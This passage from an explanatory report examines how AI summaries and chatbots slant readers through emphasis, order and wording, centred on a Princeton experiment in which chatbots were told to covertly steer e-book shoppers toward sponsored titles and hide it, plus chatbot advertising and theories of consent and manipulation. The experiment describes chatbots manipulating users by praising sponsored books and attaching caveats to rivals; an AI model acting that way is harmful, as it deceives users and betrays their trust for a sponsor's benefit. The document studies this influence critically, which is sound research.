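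The researchers measured this large effect using only cases in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. In the earlier version of the paper, that happened to about 4% of reviews. The models more often turned a positive review into a neutral summary. Three of them did this with 6% or 7% of reviews, and the fourth did it with 21%. The experiment therefore shows that misreporting a customer's verdict can strongly affect buyers, but AI summaries might not increase sales on average. It also provides little evidence about summaries that get the verdict right and differ only in emphasis.

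Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, 15 of them for summaries, and none worked on every model. Telling the model to preserve the tone and not omit the middle reduced changes of tone in one model's review summaries from 34.5% to 25.5%, but increased them in another's from 14.9% to 24.0%. With Llama-3-8B, making negative words less likely reduced changes of tone only from 14.5% to 13.6%, while the share of summaries relying on the opening rose from 7.0% to 18.4%. Summarising each third of a text separately made that model's summaries more complete, but 15.1% of them relied on the opening. A developer would have to test a remedy on its own model and texts, and check whether it makes anything else worse.

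### Readers who know little about the subject

People who know nothing else about a subject can't tell what a summary has left out. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) studied opinions about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. It randomly assigned people to AI answers that drew on information either for or against the system, in a neutral or flattering tone. The slant of the information strongly affected opinions, and flattery had a smaller effect of its own. Both effects were weaker among people who had already come across ranked-choice voting.

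The slant influenced people more if they regarded machines as inherently objective, and less if they already trusted AI. These results seem to conflict, since both groups view AI favourably, but perhaps people who trust it have used it more and know its weaknesses better. Consistent with this, Fisher and colleagues found that a slanted chatbot had slightly less influence on people who knew more about AI. But neither experiment randomly assigned trust or knowledge, so other differences between people could explain the results.

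The voting experiment tested more than emphasis, because information for and against a policy differs in its facts as well as its priorities. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in which political knowledge rose as much after talking to a chatbot as after searching the internet, across several models and prompting strategies. The two results are compatible, because people can learn true facts from a chatbot and still form an opinion that depends on which facts it presented.

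Emphasis can also vary with the reader. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same questions from their own accounts just before the US midterm elections. Each person asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of every answer without being told which setting had produced it.

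With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone, so they think the slant comes from what the answers emphasise. They inferred this by elimination from preliminary data, and the shift is small. But if they are right, Epstein and Robertson's warning that regulators could miss slant in customised search rankings also applies to what chatbots emphasise.

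### Whether a summary can be neutral

In the published peer reviews of Alessa and colleagues' paper, one reviewer argued that a change of emphasis may be reasonable editorial judgement, and that without human summaries for comparison, nobody could tell whether the models did worse than people. The researchers replied that they had chosen texts where editorial judgement should not apply, because all parts of an interview are equally valid. The senior reviewer who weighed the arguments disagreed, saying that if that were true, "there would be no point in summarization". This is a strong reply, because people want summaries so that someone else will pick out what matters. Anyone who calls a summary slanted therefore needs a standard for how much emphasis each point deserves.

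A summary could give each point the same share of space that it has in the sources. This is easy to measure, and it would catch the missing deliveries in summary A. But length is a poor guide to importance. The tablet review has more about apps and wallpaper than about the decision to return the tablet. A proportional summary also reproduces any slant in its sources, and if there are many sources, someone has to decide which ones to count. Giving each side equal space can mislead when the evidence is lopsided. Equal space for the benefits and dangers of raw milk, for example, would make the medical evidence look evenly divided.

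Matching expert opinion would solve the raw milk problem, but it works less well when experts disagree or when the question is about values. A traffic engineer can estimate how many accidents the street closure prevented, but has no special authority on how many slow deliveries are worth accepting to prevent one accident. People also choose what to become experts in, so their choice may reflect what they already find important. For example, Karell and colleagues took one of their human-written accounts of the Seattle strike from a university consortium on civil rights and labour history, whose members may well find strikes more important than other historians do.

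Another test is whether people on all sides accept the summary as fair. Supporters and opponents of the closure would quickly spot what A and B leave out. But people are poor judges of a slant they share, as the experiments with writing assistants showed, and people who know little about a subject may accept almost anything. A group could also reject a summary because it includes a true fact that hurts their case, so if every side must approve it, the writer may have to drop the facts that matter most to the decision. The result also depends on who counts as a side, since a panel of residents and shopkeepers might not notice that the delivery drivers' problem had been left out.

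These standards can also conflict. GPT-4o's accounts of anti-Black race riots leaned liberal by Shu and colleagues' measure. If they leaned liberal because they focus on the victims, moving the accounts towards the political centre might please more readers but make them worse history.

A more modest approach is to test whether a summary leaves readers with the same opinions as its source. The council could randomly assign residents to read the full report, A or B, and then ask them about the closure. If A's readers were more favourable than the report's readers, the summary would have added that slant, even if every sentence in it was true. Detecting an effect as small as the default version's in Shu and colleagues' experiment (d = 0.14) would take about 800 people per group, so the test is practical for a widely used summary but not for every chatbot answer. It also measures slant only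 relative to the source. If the council had left the deliveries out of its own report, a summary could pass the test and still give the drivers a reason to complain.

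## A shopping chatbot that favours some products

A company that earns money from sponsors has a reason to slant its chatbot's recommendations on purpose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University tested how much this could change what people choose. Their two experiments also compared the effect of showing a product first with the effect of describing it more attractively.

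### The five conditions

In January and February 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. They expected to receive the book they chose. Some used a search engine, and the others asked a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time. Three were American (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2) and two were Chinese (Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2).

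From the books each person saw, the software secretly picked a random fifth to count as sponsored. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books were on average no better than the others and no closer to what the person had asked for. Without any promotion, people would therefore have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

About 400 people took part in each of five conditions. In the search condition, each page listed ten books, with the two sponsored ones at the top. The neutral chatbot showed a swipeable row of five books, with the sponsored one first. It gave each book's ordinary catalogue description and was instructed to ignore sponsorship.

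The persuasive chatbot had the same display but wrote its own description of every book. Its instructions were to "strongly nudge" people towards the sponsored one and never to reveal this. The labelled chatbot had the same goal, but the researchers warned people that it would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those books. The covert chatbot had to persuade people without their noticing and keep all its descriptions to a similar length.

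| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | 95% confidence interval | Appeal of each sponsored book relative to each unsponsored one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 18.3–26.5% | 1.2 |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 22.5–31.2% | 1.5 |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 56.4–65.9% | 6.3 |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 50.6–60.4% | 5.0 |
| Covert chatbot | 40.7% | 35.9–45.5% | 2.7 |

The last column adjusts for the fact that there were four times as many unsponsored books as sponsored ones. For the persuasive chatbot, it is 61.2 / (38.8 / 4) = 6.3.

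### Position compared with wording

Placing sponsored books first in the neutral chatbot's row made people choose them more often than the 20% expected by chance. Placing them first in the search results had no detectable effect. The gap between the two conditions was 4.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, so these results do not show that position matters more in a chat. After correction for multiple comparisons, the data are compatible with anything from 4 points fewer in the chat to 13 points more.

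The search engine promoted two books on a page of ten, while the chatbot promoted one in a row of five, and anyone who stopped swiping through the row early would have missed the later books. The chatbot could also reword a request before searching the catalogue, so the groups may have seen different books. A cleaner comparison would show the same five books in the same layout, with and without a conversation.

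Both position effects are much smaller than those in Epstein and Robertson's search experiments, perhaps because these participants were regular readers who could rely on their own tastes.

Persuasive wording had a far larger effect. The persuasive chatbot used the same display as the neutral one, so position cannot explain the 34.4-point gap between them, which is about five times the 6.8 points by which the neutral chatbot exceeded chance. But the persuasive chatbot was instructed not to be afraid to be explicit, so it behaved more like a salesperson than a slanted list. The covert chatbot better represents influence built into an ordinary-looking answer, and 40.7% of the people who used it still chose a sponsored book.

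These figures could overstate what a real shop would achieve, because people did not have to pay for their book and the researchers asked them not to look up any of the titles elsewhere. In Wang and colleagues' shopping experiment, people who read customer reviews after an AI summary often moved away from the summary. But Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, and they note that a real advertiser could promote books that suited the reader and might persuade more people.

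The researchers found no statistically significant differences between the five models within any condition. But only about 80 people used each model in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable difference. With the persuasive instructions, for example, 47.6% of people using GPT-5.2 chose a sponsored book, compared with 67.9% of those using Claude Opus 4.5.

### How the descriptions favoured a book

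To find out what the chatbots had done, Salvi and colleagues defined eleven strategies, six that make a book more appealing and five that make it less appealing. Three language models checked every description in the 1,207 conversations with persuasive, labelled and covert chatbots for these strategies. A strategy counted as present only if all three models found it.

The persuasive chatbots gave sponsored books glowing praise 96 percentage points more often than other books. They also tied sponsored books to the person's stated tastes 65 points more often. Unsponsored books more often came with caveats or warnings (by 55 points) or with a flat description that read like a genre label (by 42 points). Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The chatbots mostly steered people through emphasis, length and tone, and rarely through praise that the catalogue plainly contradicted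 (3 points).

The researchers then looked for the strategies that best predicted whether someone chose a sponsored book. For each conversation, they calculated how unevenly the chatbot had used each strategy:

Δ = share of sponsored descriptions with the strategy − share of unsponsored descriptions with it

They reversed the sign for strategies that make a book less appealing, so that a positive Δ always favours the sponsored book. They then fitted this equation, in which each β is the effect associated with one strategy:

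P(chose a sponsored book) = a + β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + … + β₁₁Δ₁₁ + adjustments for condition and model

The largest reliable coefficient, 20.9 percentage points, was for caveats and warnings about unsponsored books. Suppose a chatbot attaches a caveat to two of the four unsponsored books and none to the sponsored one. Then Δ = 0.5, and the equation predicts that the person is about 10 percentage points (0.5 × 20.9) more likely to choose the sponsored book. The coefficient was 18.9 points for flat descriptions of unsponsored books and 11.8 points for appeals to personal taste. Praise did not significantly predict the choice.

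Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots persuaded people more by diminishing the alternatives than by promoting the sponsored book. This may be true, but the analysis can't establish it. The chatbots praised almost every sponsored book, which left few conversations without praise for comparison, so praise could have had a large effect that the analysis didn't detect. The coefficients are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 31.0 for caveats and 3.8 to 19.8 for appeals to taste. Once the researchers controlled for length and tone, no single strategy remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

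A deeper problem is that the results on strategies are correlational. The researchers randomly assigned each chatbot's instructions, but what the chatbot wrote also depended on what each person said. Suppose someone asks for a novel about the Second World War, and the sponsored book is the only one of the five that fits. Even an honest chatbot would warn that the other four are about something else, and the person would probably choose the sponsored book because it fits. The caveats would then predict the choice without causing it. The researchers acknowledge that features of the conversation could have affected both the wording and the choice.

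A further experiment could settle this by keeping the sponsored book's description the same and randomly varying the descriptions of the other books. If people chose the sponsored book more often when the other descriptions were short and full of caveats, playing down the alternatives would be one reason they chose it.

Differences in wording also help to explain why the covert chatbot persuaded fewer people than the openly persuasive one. The eleven strategies statistically account for 57% of the 20.5-point gap, and adding length and tone accounts for over 90%. Length seems to matter most, and the covert chatbot was instructed to keep its descriptions similar in length. That instruction may be part of the reason it persuaded fewer people, so an advertiser who left it out might persuade more people without many more of them noticing. Even with the instruction, the covert chatbot wrote 29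 more words about sponsored books than about the others.

### The "Sponsored" label

People who saw the warning and the labels chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, compared with 61.2% for those who saw neither. The difference of 5.7 points was not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels like those in existing online shops are "necessary but far from sufficient". The claim that they are far from sufficient is well supported, since more than half of the people who saw the warning and labels still chose a sponsored book.

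It is much less certain that the labels had no effect. After correction for multiple comparisons, the interval for their effect runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The persuasive wording had added 34.4 points, so the labels could have removed as much as 44% of its effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison found a 28% reduction when they warned people about ChatGPT's political bias. A reduction of that size would be about 10 points here, which is well within the interval. The experiments on warnings for writing assistants left the same uncertainty.

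The average depends heavily on one model. With four of the five models, the labelled group chose fewer sponsored books, by about 10 points on average. With GPT-5.2, the labelled group chose more, by 12 points. Excluding GPT-5.2 after seeing its result would not be a fair test, but the experiment needs to be repeated with more people to check the conclusion.

The comparison also has two design weaknesses. The researchers tested the persuasive chatbot in January and the labelled one in February, so they did not randomly assign people between the two. The chatbots' instructions also differed, since the labelled one had to disclose a book's sponsorship whenever it discussed the book. It sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality, which could have offset part of the label's benefit. Otherwise it used much the same strategies as the persuasive chatbot, so the label did not make it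 more restrained.

What a disclosure says may matter more than whether there is one. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), about 1,500 people discussed a policy with a chatbot after seeing no label, a label identifying it as AI, or a statement that it was meant to persuade them. The statement made the chatbot less persuasive. The AI label could add little information, since 98% of those without one already knew they were talking to a chatbot.

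The "Sponsored" labels had little effect, possibly because the label appears on the favoured book, while much of the slant may lie in what the chatbot writes about the other four. Shoppers can see from the label that somebody paid, but they still have to work out that the other descriptions may be slanted too. This can't be the full explanation, because the researchers had also warned people that the chatbot would promote certain books.

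### Whether people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of those picks that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Noticed bias | Average detection score | Kept the book | Kept it after learning the truth |
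|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled chatbot | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Covert chatbot | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

About one person in nine reported bias even in the search and neutral conditions, but their picks were not much better than guesses. In the persuasive condition, those who reported bias picked correctly about 80% of the time. Most people who missed the promotion therefore did not notice that anything was being promoted, rather than noticing and picking the wrong book.

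The labelled condition shows a weakness in the question. Everyone in it was warned and shown the labels, yet only 39.9% said they had noticed bias. Some of the others may have ignored the labels. Some may have noticed them but considered them ordinary advertising, or felt that a chatbot that openly promotes a book isn't biased. Everyone who didn't report bias scored zero, so the 35.1% probably understates how many knew which books were sponsored.

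That ambiguity matters less for the unlabelled chatbots, whose users had no label to discount. In their case, the low scores are good evidence that most users did not recognise the promotion while it was happening.

### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people valued the book they had been steered towards. After the shopping task, they let each participant choose between keeping the book and receiving $1. They then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the same choice again.

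Before participants learned the truth, they kept their book about as often in every condition, with no significant differences. The researchers take this as a sign of "genuine conviction", because people talked into a book they didn't want should have been more willing to swap it for cash. Participants' other answers fit this interpretation. Those who had used the persuasive chatbot were about as confident that the book suited them, and about as likely to say they would read it within a month, as those who had used search.

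However, about 62% of people in the persuasive condition preferred one dollar to their book, even though the books cost $7.40 on average. Some may have found cash more convenient, and people in the other conditions were no keener on their books, but it is hard to conclude from this result that people strongly wanted the books.

More importantly, the experiment changed which book people chose, but the offer had them compare that book only with a dollar, not with the other books. If a reader would enjoy either of two novels but prefer one, a chatbot that steers them to the other makes them worse off, even though they would still rather keep that novel than take a dollar. The chatbot's praise may also have made the book seem more valuable for the few minutes until the offer. In that case, keeping it would be another effect of the persuasion, not evidence of independent approval.

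The choice after the reveal is a better test of whether people endorsed their choice, because they then knew how the system had steered them. In the persuasive condition, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book (about 17%) gave it up, while 5 others switched from the dollar to the book. In the search condition, 10 of 133 (about 8%) gave it up.

The 17% figure probably understates the share of people who rejected a choice they had been steered into, because the 152 people include some who had picked an unsponsored book and had less reason to reconsider. If people kept sponsored and unsponsored books equally often, about 93 of the 152 had picked a sponsored one. If all 26 people who changed their minds were in that group, the share would be 28%.

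People in the labelled condition reacted to the reveal much as the others did, with a net fall of 5.0 points. Salvi and colleagues infer that these people learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels. People may also have changed their answer because the researcher seemed to invite it by announcing a manipulation and repeating the offer. But the fall in the search condition was only 1.2 points, which suggests that this was not the main cause.

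Neither offer let people choose again from all the books. A stronger test would show them the same books with neutral descriptions and ask them to make a new choice. If most of those who had taken the sponsored book chose it again, it would be fair to say they endorsed it. If only about a fifth did, the chatbot's wording was the main reason for their original choice.

### Advertising in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode

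OpenAI began testing advertising in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a "last resort". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the company had extended the ads to 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. It puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August the ads were bringing in $1 billion a year. That is less than a dollar a year for each weekly user, so OpenAI has plenty of room and a strong incentive to sell more.

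According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads appear to logged-in adults on the Free tier and on Go, a low-cost subscription, while more expensive plans have no ads. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. The company says it keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics, and from users it believes to be under 18. If it applies these rules well, the ads affect users' purchases far more than their votes.

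OpenAI picks an ad by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to. At launch, it said it would show the most relevant advertiser first when several were eligible. In October it described a more elaborate system. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation, and an auction helps determine which ad appears.

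The ads started as labelled boxes below the answer. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* lists where OpenAI said ads would not appear during the test, including after a user generated an image. By October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) was illustrating a new, more visual format with ads shown during image generation.

In September OpenAI also began testing "Sponsored Agents". *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published by the company, describes these as business-sponsored chatbots that a user can talk to after clicking the business's ad. Of these formats, this one most resembles Salvi and colleagues' labelled chatbot, since the user knows about the sponsor and then talks to a system that serves it. However, a user who has clicked on an ad is already interested and may expect a sales pitch.

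Google shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October the company announced an expansion to ten more countries, promised clear labels, and introduced ads on follow-up questions in the United States. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) describes a single answer with four sponsored placements. *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) reports that Google is also preparing to show ads in Gemini and plans to use conversations to identify when someone may want to buy something.

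Some of Google's experiments make advertising harder to tell apart from the answer. *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) describes ads that looked like normal AI Mode text with ordinary links, under the word "Sponsored". *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products* (Schwartz, 2026) describes another test, in which Google seemed to mix paid and unpaid products under a heading that could read "Sponsored" or "All products". Schwartz, who covers search engines for a living, could not tell from screenshots whether the items under "All products" were paid for, so ordinary shoppers would probably do no better. Both were tests, and Google may never adopt either format widely.

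### The promise that answers stay independent

OpenAI promises that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and that it will always label them and separate them visually from the answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the system that selects ads runs separately from the one that writes replies, so a delay in selecting ads doesn't hold up the reply.

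If OpenAI keeps this promise, Salvi and colleagues' 61.2% is a poor estimate of what ChatGPT's ads do. Their persuasive chatbot wrote the advice and the advertisement as one text, so it could add caveats to its descriptions of rival products, which an ad in a box below the answer cannot do. The experiment is a better estimate of what could happen if a company stopped separating ads from answers. Companies have a clear financial incentive to do so, since changing the wording had about five times the effect of putting the product first.

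Even when ads are strictly separated from the chatbot's answers, the conversation still determines which ad appears. OpenAI's illustration shows tips for planning a potluck, followed by an ad for an enchilada kit. The tips may be impartial and still make the reader more interested in the kit, and some of the reader's trust in the tips may carry over to the ad.

Running ads on separate software also doesn't prove that a chatbot's answers are independent of advertisers. A company could still favour them through the model's training or its hidden instructions. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, but a user could not tell from a single answer.

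In March 2026 OpenAI reported that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them. It didn't say what the metrics were. Such figures could show that people dislike ads, but they are a weak test for hidden influence. Salvi and colleagues' participants rated their overall experience at 4.16 out of 5 with both the neutral chatbot and the persuasive one, even though the persuasive one had more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book.

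An outside audit could help show whether a shopping chatbot favours companies that advertise on it. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the ads on the free and low-cost tiers. To test the chatbot's answers, an auditor could ask the same shopping questions hundreds of times before and after a company starts advertising, and do the same for similar companies that don't advertise. Suppose the advertiser's share of recommendations rose from 20% to 26% while the others' rose from 20% to 21%. The extra 5 points would be a reason for suspicion, but not proof, because the company might have started advertising just as it launched a well-reviewed product. The auditor would also need to compare the length of each product's description and the caveats it includes, since the chatbot could name every company equally often and still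 recommend only one of them warmly.

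## Can users consent to influence they do not notice?

People who take part in an experiment agree to it beforehand, and the researchers usually explain afterwards what they did. Someone who uses a chatbot or a writing assistant at home accepts the terms of service and starts typing. There is a simple argument that this person has not agreed to let the system's ordering and emphasis change their views:

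1. People consent to an influence only if they know about it and can refuse it.
2. Users seldom notice how a system's presentation steers them.
3. So using the system does not amount to consenting to be steered by it.

The experiments support the second premise for most users, though about half of the people who talked to a slanted chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' study recognised the slant.

The argument has a gap, however, because people can know about an influence without noticing it. A patient can consent to an operation under anaesthetic and notice none of it. A volunteer in a drug trial can agree in advance not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Users could likewise consent to unnoticed influence if they learned enough about it first, so the argument also has to assume that they don't learn enough. With most chatbots they probably don't, since even the developers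 may not know which views a model favours.

### General consent and later approval

The first premise may be too strict. Few people think a newspaper's readers have to approve the order of each day's stories. People also use many things they know to be imperfect, and someone who uses a chatbot knowing that it makes mistakes has accepted some risk of a slanted answer.

General consent covers only what a person could reasonably expect. The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, discusses an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether other people's emotions affected what they posted. Facebook claimed that users had consented by accepting its terms of service. Yeung replies that users could not have expected such an experiment, and that Facebook itself had probably not contemplated it when they accepted the terms. Similarly, a user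 who expects a chatbot to make occasional errors that favour no particular side has not accepted errors that always favour one party or sponsor. Accepting the terms is also weak evidence that users know what they contain. Yeung cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies of the services a person uses would take 244 hours a year.

Approval after the fact is another possible substitute for consent. In the Princeton shopping experiment, most people who had kept their book still kept it after learning which books had been sponsored. Such approval weakens a complaint, but it isn't permission, just as a neighbour who borrows a bicycle without asking has no permission even if the owner turns out not to mind. The influence may also have caused the approval, since a slanted system can change the views by which people later judge it.

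The first premise also requires that people can refuse the influence, which is different from refusing the option it favours. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, replies to critics that nudges leave human agency fully intact because they do not compromise freedom of choice. A voter can pick the last party on a chatbot's list, but may still have come close to picking the first because of its position. A voter who does pick the first can't tell whether its position mattered. To refuse the influence, users need a different display, such as a setting that reverses the order, or a rival service without the slant. Otherwise they can only stop using the tool, which is hard for someone who needs it at work.

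### Some order is unavoidable

If the argument applies to chatbots, it also seems to apply to menus, ballots and newspapers, whose readers never consented to their order either. In a well-known reply, Thaler and Sunstein's *Libertarian Paternalism* describes a company cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food affects what people choose. She could arrange it to make customers as well off as possible, arrange it at random or arrange it to harm them. Thaler and Sunstein ask whether anyone would advocate the last two. Their *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003) concludes more generally that some paternalism is unavoidable, because default rules, framing and starting points inevitably influence people whose preferences are not fully formed.

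The fact that something has to come first is a good reply to anyone who wants a display with no influence, but it doesn't justify any particular display. An official who has to put some name first on a ballot can't give that as a reason for choosing a cousin's name. A developer whose chatbot opens with a sponsor's product likewise needs a reason for choosing that product. Goldin (2015), in *Which Way to Nudge*, accepts that governments can't avoid deciding how choices are presented and considers how they should decide which option to favour, for example by following the majority's choices or minimising the number of people who opt out. Following the majority would be a poor rule for a chatbot that answers political questions, because putting the most popular view first could make it more popular still.

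Random order is also more reasonable for political questions than in the cafeteria example, where the director can reject it because people widely agree that some food is healthier. People don't agree in that way about which party is better, which is why New Hampshire rotates the names on its ballots. Suppose 53% of people support closing the main street after reading the benefits first, and 47% after reading the costs first. If the chatbot picks the order at random for each answer, support averages 50%, and nobody at the company has chosen which side the order favors.

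The order still influences individuals when a coin decides it, though. At least 6 people in 100 would have given a different answer if the coin had landed the other way. Random order is also a bad idea when the order carries information. Someone who asks about chest pain should read the advice to call an ambulance first.

Letting users choose the order comes closer to real consent. If a user asks to see the drawbacks first, they know about the order and could have picked another. But the developer still has to set a default order for users who don't choose, and many won't. Some who do choose may ask to see the side they already favour first.

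A third option is to show several views side by side, so that a reader can compare the case for closing the street with the case against it. Someone still has to decide which views to include and which one goes on the left, but readers would be less likely to miss a whole side of the argument.

None of these methods deals with wording, which had a much larger effect than position in the Princeton experiment. The argument that some influence is unavoidable is also weaker for wording, because a chatbot has to name some book first but doesn't have to attach caveats only to unsponsored books.

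### Whether unnoticed influence is manipulation

Some unchosen influence is inevitable, so lack of consent alone can't make influence wrong. One way to identify the objectionable cases is to ask which are manipulative. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. As Klenk (2021) explains in *(Online) manipulation*, influence is hidden on their view when people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision. This fits the consent argument closely, because a shopper can discount a salesperson's flattery only if they know they are being flattered.

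Yeung is concerned with how the influence adapts. She compares a speed hump, which is the same for every driver, with the directions in Google Maps, which change as soon as a driver ignores them. She calls the second kind a hypernudge, a nudge that a company continually adjusts using data about the individual and about everyone else. The driver remains free to take another road, as Sunstein would point out, but the system then bases a new suggestion on that choice. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could work the same way, by learning which arguments a user responds to and leading with those. The display would then have changed since the user consented to it.

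Klenk denies that manipulation has to be hidden. In one example, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. The daughter may see exactly what he is doing and still cancel the trip out of guilt. In another, a woman who works in online marketing recognises that advertisers are targeting her with baby products because of her age, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

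Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, then whether a salesperson manipulates a customer depends on whether the customer sees through the pitch. The hidden-influence view also encourages governments to educate users instead of restraining the people who influence them. Klenk acknowledges that defining manipulation as attempted hidden influence would avoid the first problem, but notes that some defenders of the view reject that change.

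On Klenk's own account, manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator tries to make someone do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. For example, a chatbot developer might test two orders for listing products and keep whichever sells more, without caring whether it helps customers see why a product suits them. This definition doesn't make all manipulation wrong, and he suspects that parents often manipulate small children permissibly.

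The accounts give different answers about an accidental slant, a slant the developer chose and a slant somebody paid for.

An accidental slant is not manipulation on either account. Suppose a chatbot names a large party first because the party appears often in its training text. Nobody is trying to steer voters, so nobody is hiding an attempt or carelessly choosing a method. But voters have not consented to the slant, and it could influence them as much as a deliberate one. The consent argument therefore applies to more cases than the concept of manipulation does. If an audit reveals the slant and the company leaves it in place because users like the answers, the slant is no longer just an accident, even if the company still has no wish to change anyone's vote.

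The two accounts differ on what makes a slant chosen by the developer manipulative. Suppose a company has its chatbot begin answers about road schemes with accidents. On the hidden-influence view, the company is manipulating users if it hides this policy, and publishing the policy prominently would remove the problem. For Klenk, the company's purpose matters more. If it puts accidents first because it thinks they are the most important consideration and wants users to understand them, it isn't careless about users' reasons. But if it chose that order only because it produced the most support in a trial, it is manipulating users even if it publishes the policy.

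The clearest case is a shopping chatbot that secretly promotes sponsors. Its developers would be manipulating people on both accounts, provided that some customers fall for it. The accounts differ on whether adding a "Sponsored" label matters. On the hidden-influence view it does, because it reveals part of the influence, though perhaps not the faint praise for the other products. On Klenk's view the label makes no difference if the company still picks whatever wording sells. Klenk's view seems right about the company's conduct, but the hidden-influence view better explains why customers have a particular complaint when there is no label, since they lack the fact that would have put them on guard.

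### What a user would have to know

"Telling users about bias" can mean at least three things, which differ in how much they help users decide whether to accept the influence.

| What users learn | Example | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| That bias exists | "Answers may be slanted." | Be more careful, without knowing in which direction to correct |
| What the bias is | "Answers about road schemes usually put benefits before costs." | Look for the costs or use another source |
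| How it is acting now | "This answer leaves out slower deliveries. Show the costs first?" | Check the missing point and compare the two orders |

Yeung illustrates the gap between the first two with a pair of imaginary notices about Facebook's news feed. In the first, users read that the company designed its algorithm to promote its commercial success. She thinks this would not authorise the company to sway an election, because users could not infer from it that the company might do so. In the second, they read that the algorithm encourages them to favour the candidates Facebook favours. People who keep using the news feed after reading that might have given what she calls "second order consent", agreeing in advance that the company may withhold a certain kind of information. The drug trial volunteer gives this kind of consent. But few people read such notices, and Yeung doubts that they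 can easily do without the services.

*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024), a review of experiments on disclosed nudges, proposes that people are protected from manipulation only if they know at least that a nudge is present and what it aims to make them do. The first row of the table meets neither requirement, because a user learns only that there might be a slant somewhere. An accidental slant has no aim, so the nearest equivalent is its direction, which someone has to measure before anyone can disclose it.

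Disclosure at the moment of influence is the most useful kind but also the hardest to provide. Yeung describes a paradox identified by Nissenbaum, in which a notice detailed enough to inform people would overwhelm them, while a simple notice would leave out what they need. Chatbots make this harder because the slant can change with every question. If a developer's software can detect that an answer has accidentally left something out, the developer could add the missing information instead of disclosing the omission. Disclosure at the moment of influence therefore makes most sense for choices that the company wants to keep, such as a paid placement.

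### Whether disclosed nudges still work

The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that nudges "work best in the dark". If so, nudges would lose much of their effect if a company disclosed them. In *Warning: You are about to be nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this with a form on which people say how doctors should treat them if they become too ill to decide. The participants, alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times*, knew that the form had no legal force.

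Participants received a form with answers already ticked, either in favour of prolonging life or in favour of comfort. Before or after filling it in, each person learned that the answers had been ticked in advance and that other people had the opposite ones ticked. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table gives the share of answers that favoured comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

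| | Comfort already ticked | Prolonging life already ticked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning yet | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Warned beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Told afterwards, second form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

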